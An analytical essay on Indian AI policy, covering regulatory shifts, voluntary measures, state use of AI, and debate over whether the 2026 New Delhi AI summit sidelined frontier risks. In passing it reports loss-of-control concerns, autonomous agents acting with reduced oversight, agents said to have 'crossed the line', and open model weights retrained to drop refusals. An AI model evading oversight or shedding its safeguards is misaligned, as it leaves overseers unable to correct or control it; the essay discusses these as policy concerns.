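Mohanty and Sahu say that the government has "oscillated" between a hands-off approach and a more interventionist one since 2022, and that this has caused confusion. They attribute the shifts to disagreement inside the government. MeitY prefers a light touch, while a member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council has called for "proactive regulatory intervention". Another official who worked on AI policy told them that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. They relied partly on 17 anonymous interviews, so readers cannot check every claim, but their account fits the events of March 2024 well. It also makes the criticism apply more directly to Modi, because settling disputes between ministries and agencies is part of a prime minister's job.

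The government's defence is that policy should follow the technology. This works well for the biggest change, from "no law" in 2025 to "probably a law" in 2026. The guidelines and Prasada's statement both included the words "at this stage", and Krishnan said in July that he and Vaishnaw had always meant to regulate when the time was right, so critics who call the change a broken promise have a weak case. But the government has not explained its reasoning. The guidelines depended on an assessment of risks, and Vaishnaw now says that the risks have crossed a threshold, but he has not said which risks or where the threshold lies, so companies can't predict what would change the policy again.

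The deepfake rules also look like adaptation, because MeitY saw a growing harm, consulted on a draft and then issued binding duties. The missed deadline for the consultation paper looks more like improvisation. Vaishnaw announced the deadline in the same speech in which he said he would ask his department to write the paper, so the department had probably not got far with it.

### Reliance on voluntary measures

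Some critics also say the government depends too much on companies' goodwill. One expert told Mohanty and Sahu that people who stand to profit from AI cannot be left to decide its future. Another said that self-regulation does little to separate good actors from bad ones.

The government replies that existing laws cover most harms, and for many everyday cases it is right. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can face prosecution under the penal code and the IT Act, and consumer law covers false advertising for AI products. But Mohanty and Sahu also describe gaps. One expert gave the example of a hospital that collects health data for a diagnosis and then uses it to train an AI model without the patient's knowledge. Mohanty and Sahu suggest considering a right to object to automated decisions and a right to compensation for misuse of AI.

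The reply is even weaker on timing. Prasada named the DPDP Act among the laws the guidelines rely on, but most of the Act is not yet in force. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) also state that the IndiaAI Mission "has instituted" a safety institute to draft standards and test systems, but the institute had still not been formally constituted almost a year later. A voluntary system needs someone who can check whether companies keep their word, and the institute was not yet ready to do that.

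The other standard reply is that early legislation would hurt innovation. In *AI governance guidelines*, the consultancy EY praises the guidelines on these grounds, calling them pragmatic and "innovation-friendly". EY sells advice to companies that adopt AI, so it has an interest in rapid adoption. None of the industry representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed wanted a standalone AI law. Google has asked India to focus on how people use AI, which would put more of the burden on businesses that deploy models and less on developers such as Google. Despite its own commercial interest, Microsoft has called for new laws on "highly capable AI foundation models".

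People with less to gain also supported the light approach. In 2024, most of the academics, activists and other civil society representatives in the Carnegie India study agreed that India should not yet pass a comprehensive AI law. Some academics feared that strict rules would limit their own access to AI systems for research. But one scholar called the innovation argument a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies.

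The events of March 2024 support the argument against hurried licensing of AI models. They provide little evidence for or against narrower duties, such as independent audits of AI used in lending or policing, and neither side offers figures on what such duties would cost. The 2024 consensus is also two years old, and the government itself now says the risks have grown.

### Strict duties for platforms, few for the state

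A different objection, from Pattanaik (2026) in *From Guidelines to Law*, is that India's AI rules apply almost entirely to platforms and private companies. The essay begins with a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because Telangana's welfare software confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Officials accepted the result, and no law required anyone to explain or review it. Pattanaik wants an AI Act that holds the state to the same standard as businesses.

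Platforms have three hours to obey a takedown order, but the guidelines give citizens no new way to appeal when a government system wrongly rejects them. Pattanaik is, if anything, too generous in describing the data protection law as "up and running", and state agencies will have wide exemptions from it even once it is.

The government could answer that the IT Act is mainly a law about online services, so MeitY cannot use it to regulate police forces or welfare offices. This explains the imbalance in the February rules, but it is also a good argument for a new statute. Pattanaik adds that a single ministry writes the rules under the IT Act without a vote in parliament, which makes them "easy to issue and just as easy to reverse". An Act of parliament would be harder to reverse, so it would give companies more of the clarity that Modi promised them.

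Vaishnaw does not appear to have said whether the consultation paper will cover the state's own use of AI. The closest he came in October was a plan to approve a list of companies that may bid for AI projects in central and state departments. Aryan describes the plan as a way to keep the departments' use of AI safe and defined. Vetting suppliers might reduce the number of faulty systems that departments buy, but it would not have required the officials in Telangana to check the widow's case before they stopped her rice.

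## Whether the focus on development plays down the risks of advanced AI

AI safety researchers complain that the focus on development leaves too little room for frontier risks. They mainly criticize the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, and a passage near the end of Modi's opening speech gives them some support. In the text on PMINDIA, he divided the world into people who find "fear" in AI and talk about nothing else, and people who find "fortune", and said that "India does not see fear in AI."

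Modi did not say whom he was dismissing. He may have meant only people who ignore AI's benefits, but his best-known critics do not fit that description. Four days earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, had published advice from its leaders addressed to him. *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026) praised India's "clear focus on impact" before raising any dangers.

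Critics who quote only the lines about fear and fortune leave out the parts of the speech that acknowledge AI's risks. Modi compared AI with nuclear power, admitting that it could be destructive, and said humanity should give AI "the open sky" but "keep the command in our own hands". The German broadcaster DW interpreted the speech as a call for responsible governance (Kapoor, 2026, *India AI summit*).

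Modi's example of staying in command of AI is a driver using satellite navigation. This suits a chatbot better than an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own. At the same summit Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said agents can work for hours or days with their users' login details. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," he said, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. Bengio was not answering Modi, but such an agent may act long before its user reviews the decision.

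### The risks Modi named in 2026

In the February speech, Modi raised concerns about deepfakes, which he said were destabilising open societies, and about children's safety. He also objected to AI that reduces people to "data points".

At the G7 summit on 17 June, Modi spoke again about children and deepfakes, and added misinformation and cyber fraud. He also spoke directly about frontier models, but as an opportunity for cybersecurity, saying that democratic countries should have access to them to protect their critical infrastructure. In his November message to the world's stock exchanges, he discussed only cybersecurity and the markets, and called for preparation against volatility, Open Magazine reports.

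None of these three texts mentions an AI system escaping its operators' control or AI helping someone build a biological weapon. Modi came closest at the G7, where he likened his MANAV vision to the Pope's call for "meaningful human control" of AI.

In his G7 remarks, also on PMINDIA, Modi asked for measures that safety researchers want, including AI that is safe by design and common international standards and testing frameworks, with civil aviation as a model. But he did not name the risks of advanced AI, which matters because testers look for the harms they are told to look for. A test of whether a model produces deepfakes does not show whether it would help an attacker make a pathogen.

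### The safety critics' argument

Critics argue that summits influence what governments prepare for, and that the New Delhi summit moved attention from safety to adoption. AI is advancing so quickly, they say, that losing a year of preparation is harmful.

Some evidence supports the first step. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, dealt with the dangers of advanced AI. According to Bello's timeline, Britain set up a national institute to test AI models around that time, and a network of such institutes first met a year later. India announced its own institute in January 2025. Governments might have done all this anyway, but a summit gives them a deadline and an audience for their announcements.

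Few people dispute that the agenda of AI summits has moved from safety towards development. Before the New Delhi summit, Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* described seven working groups, one of them on safety. Afterwards, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described a shift in the global agenda from safety towards spreading AI's use and development. But the shift began before New Delhi. Transformer blamed Macron for dropping the safety focus at the Paris summit a year earlier, and expected New Delhi to be a slight improvement. Modi co-chaired the Paris summit, so he shares some responsibility for its change of focus.

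The critics can support the third step by quoting Modi's guests. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in New Delhi that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AI with general human-level abilities could arrive within five years. Both men's companies sell AI, which gives them reason to talk up its progress.

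Incidents are better evidence, such as the cyberattack that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Bello notes that AI did 80–90% of the work in that attack. A year later, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) reported research suggesting that no one may stay in control as AI agents gain autonomy, and said that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had "already crossed the line". Loss of control is therefore harder to dismiss as a distant worry than it was when Modi spoke.

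### Who criticised Modi, and who gave a general warning

Much of what safety researchers said in New Delhi was not about Modi. Asianet Newsable reports that Bengio warned AI would be able to do most human cognitive tasks "in a matter of years, not decades", but he does not appear to have criticised the prime minister or the summit.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the harshest language, telling the news agency AFP that governments which let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" were guilty of a "total dereliction of duty", according to Fortune (2026). His criticism applied to all governments, including India's. He was more positive about the summit itself, calling the companies' commitments there "a good sign" and hoping they would lead to binding international agreements, according to Nolan (2026) in *India's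 AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. In India in November 2026, he gave another general warning, this time about AI agents, which Hindustan Times connected to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome included none of these concerns. Some policymakers who attended also told her the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

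AI Safety Connect, which held its own one-day event for about 250 people during the summit week, had a similar complaint. "The word safety keeps missing from the title," said its co-founder Cyrus Hodes, who feared it was missing from the agenda too. His fellow co-founder, Nicolas Miailhe, told Transformer that having seven themes could dilute what Bletchley had started. Yet Miailhe also called the summit a turning point for India and the Global South, according to CIOL's *AI Safety Connect at India AI Impact Summit*. These critics wanted the summit to succeed, and they criticized its agenda and results more than Modi.

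### New Delhi's pledges and the earlier ones

Governments and companies made separate pledges in New Delhi, as they had at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

| Pledge | Who made it | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Governments, including the US and China | To work together on the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 16 AI developers from the Americas, Asia and Europe | To test their models for safety |
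| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | To cooperate on access, skills, science, energy efficiency and trustworthy AI |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, 2026 | Indian and global AI companies | To publish data on how people use AI, and to test models in more languages |

None of the four summits produced legally binding commitments, so the criticism that New Delhi produced only voluntary pledges also applies to Bletchley and Seoul. The summits' pledges differ mainly in their subject.

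The New Delhi declaration contains little about the dangers of AI. The full text, in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk", "harm" or "safety". In a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration is the best single piece of evidence for the safety critics, stronger than anything in Modi's speech.

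India could not choose the wording freely, however. The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, and in New Delhi the White House official Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." India got both the United States and China to sign the same text, and the United States might have refused tougher wording. But a government can acknowledge a risk without accepting global governance, as the United States did at Bletchley under a different president.

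The Frontier AI Commitments are more clearly India's choice. Companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so policymakers can track AI's effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket as the Indian participants. Perrigo notes that the commitments made "no overt mention" of the earlier summits' work on risk.

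The language pledge is relevant to safety because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Tamil if nobody has tested it in Tamil. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) credits the pledge to years of work by researchers and campaigners. The Future of Life Institute had asked for multilingual safety testing, so India partly met one of its requests. But the institute had also asked countries to commit to action on "loss of control" and "weapons enablement", and neither New Delhi text includes such a commitment.

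### Open code

Modi also told the summit that some countries and companies want to develop AI in secret, and that India would rather have developers share their code so that "millions of young minds" can make it safer.

This is a good argument about ordinary software. When anyone can read a program, more people look for its flaws, and the developer can send out a fix. The argument also partly applies to AI, because outside researchers can examine an open model without the developer's permission. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* warns against building critical infrastructure on closed systems that governments cannot audit.

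Other safety researchers worry because a frontier model differs from ordinary software. Its abilities come from billions of numerical settings, called weights, and reading them does not reveal most of its flaws. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and the developer's corrections do not change copies that people already have. A criminal group may therefore make its own copy of an open model more dangerous even if young programmers make theirs safer.

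The Future of Life Institute took a middle position in its advice to Modi. It supported wider access to AI for poorer countries, but wanted a proposed international AI laboratory to be able to test models for safety before giving researchers access to them. It also wanted protocols to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Modi seems to have moved partly towards restricting access to AI. At the G7 he asked for access to frontier models for "democratic nations", which is narrower than sharing code with everyone. Publishing a model's weights would make them available to undemocratic governments too. He has not explained how the two positions fit together, though he could reasonably want open code for most AI and restricted access for the most capable models.

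### The government's replies

Abhishek Singh, the chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission and one of the summit's main organisers, told Transformer beforehand that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table". He acknowledged risks but said the conversation had "moved on from Bletchley Park" and that in two years "the worst has not come true".

That last remark is weak. The critics mainly fear systems more capable than any that existed in those two years, so a quiet period is little evidence against their view. The remark looks even weaker after the reports about OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents and Vaishnaw's own statement in October that AI's risks had crossed a threshold.

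Balaraman Ravindran gives a fuller defence. He is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras who led the committee behind India's AI guidelines and chaired the summit's Safe and Trusted AI working group, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. In a Carnegie India podcast, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he described two results of the group's work:

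- **The Trusted AI Commons** is a shared library of tests, benchmarks and advice for countries with few resources. In June 2026 it was still awaiting its public launch and lacked the money to develop tools of its own.
- **A guidance note on AI governance** lists the issues a national policy should cover. Twenty-two countries endorsed it, about a quarter of the number behind the declaration. Ravindran said that almost none would have done so if it had told them what to do.

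The library and the note are both real work on safety, so it is wrong to say the summit ignored the subject. They do less to address frontier risks, because the library is mainly for countries that want to deploy AI safely and the note is as much about enabling AI as restraining it.

Ravindran also estimated that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with safety and related matters. But his count included "cross-border collaboration" and "access", which was the summit's main theme, so a session on cheap computing power for start-ups could count towards safety.

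Ravindran's better argument is about priorities. He said that in a country where AI could bring basic health care to people who lack it, it would be wrong to open the discussion with a "0.0001 percent" chance of human extinction. He gave no basis for the figure, which sounds rhetorical, and many safety researchers would put the chance far higher. But his point about where to begin does not depend on the exact figure. He also accepted that frontier risks had changed in ways that would have seemed speculative a year before.

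#### India as an adopter

Officials also say that India mostly uses frontier models and does not build them. Analysts made a similar point in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (October 2026), saying that adoption was India's more immediate concern. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that frontier AI is so concentrated in the US, and to a lesser extent China, that other countries have little leverage.

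This is a fair reason for India not to slow its own AI work, since pausing Indian applications would do almost nothing about frontier risks. But it hardly justifies leaving those risks out of a summit, because an attack using a frontier model can hit Indian banks and power stations wherever the developer is based.

Countries that buy technology can also set conditions on it. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, pointed out in New Delhi that her country builds no aircraft but owes its position as an air hub to its strict aviation standards. The Future of Life Institute suggested that India join other emerging economies in demanding safety documents and testing before release, using its market of 900 million consumers as leverage. Modi's own aviation comparison at the G7 supports much the same conclusion.

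#### The Global South's priorities

The government's most persuasive reply is that rich countries should not decide alone which AI problems matter. Some safety specialists agree. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a think tank, told Transformer that the field "has not done a good job" of including the Global South and called this a flaw. A guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast argued that the rest of the world will take part only if the agenda is widened, and that widening it is "not a dilution."

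That justifies adding subjects to the agenda, but not dropping the risks of advanced AI, because poorer countries would have fewer means to cope with a serious cyberattack or an engineered epidemic. Transformer reports that Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School and her co-authors proposed two forums to avoid having to choose: a small one on advanced AI for the leading countries and companies, and a broader one on AI in the public interest. The New Delhi summit was close to the broader forum, but the problem is that the summits no longer serve as the small one.

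India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, took a more balanced position in New York in September 2026. He spoke of using AI's opportunities while preparing for its consequences and addressing its risks, according to IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026).

### Critics who want different remedies

Some of the government's other critics think earlier summits paid too much attention to frontier risks. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) write that the pledges from Bletchley and Seoul cover "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and deal much less with present problems such as labour, competition and children's safety online.

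One essay on the AI summits argues that voluntary pledges on future dangers give an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. It does not call frontier risks imaginary, and it does not represent the views of every rights group. It questions whether campaigners should attend the summits at all, arguing that national and local fights are more potent, but still describes New Delhi as a chance to challenge the dominant ways of talking about AI. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that Amnesty also wanted enforceable rules on biometric surveillance, predictive policing and automated welfare.

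The two camps agree on some points. Both want binding rules, which the New Delhi declaration does not provide, and Brakel's list of neglected risks began with child safety. But they would write different laws. If India's promised AI law required developers to test frontier models before release, the Future of Life Institute would get much of what it asked for. A protester misidentified by police cameras would need a different rule, such as a ban on live facial recognition. Parliament could pass both, but Modi's government would probably find it easier to impose tests on foreign companies than limits on its own police.
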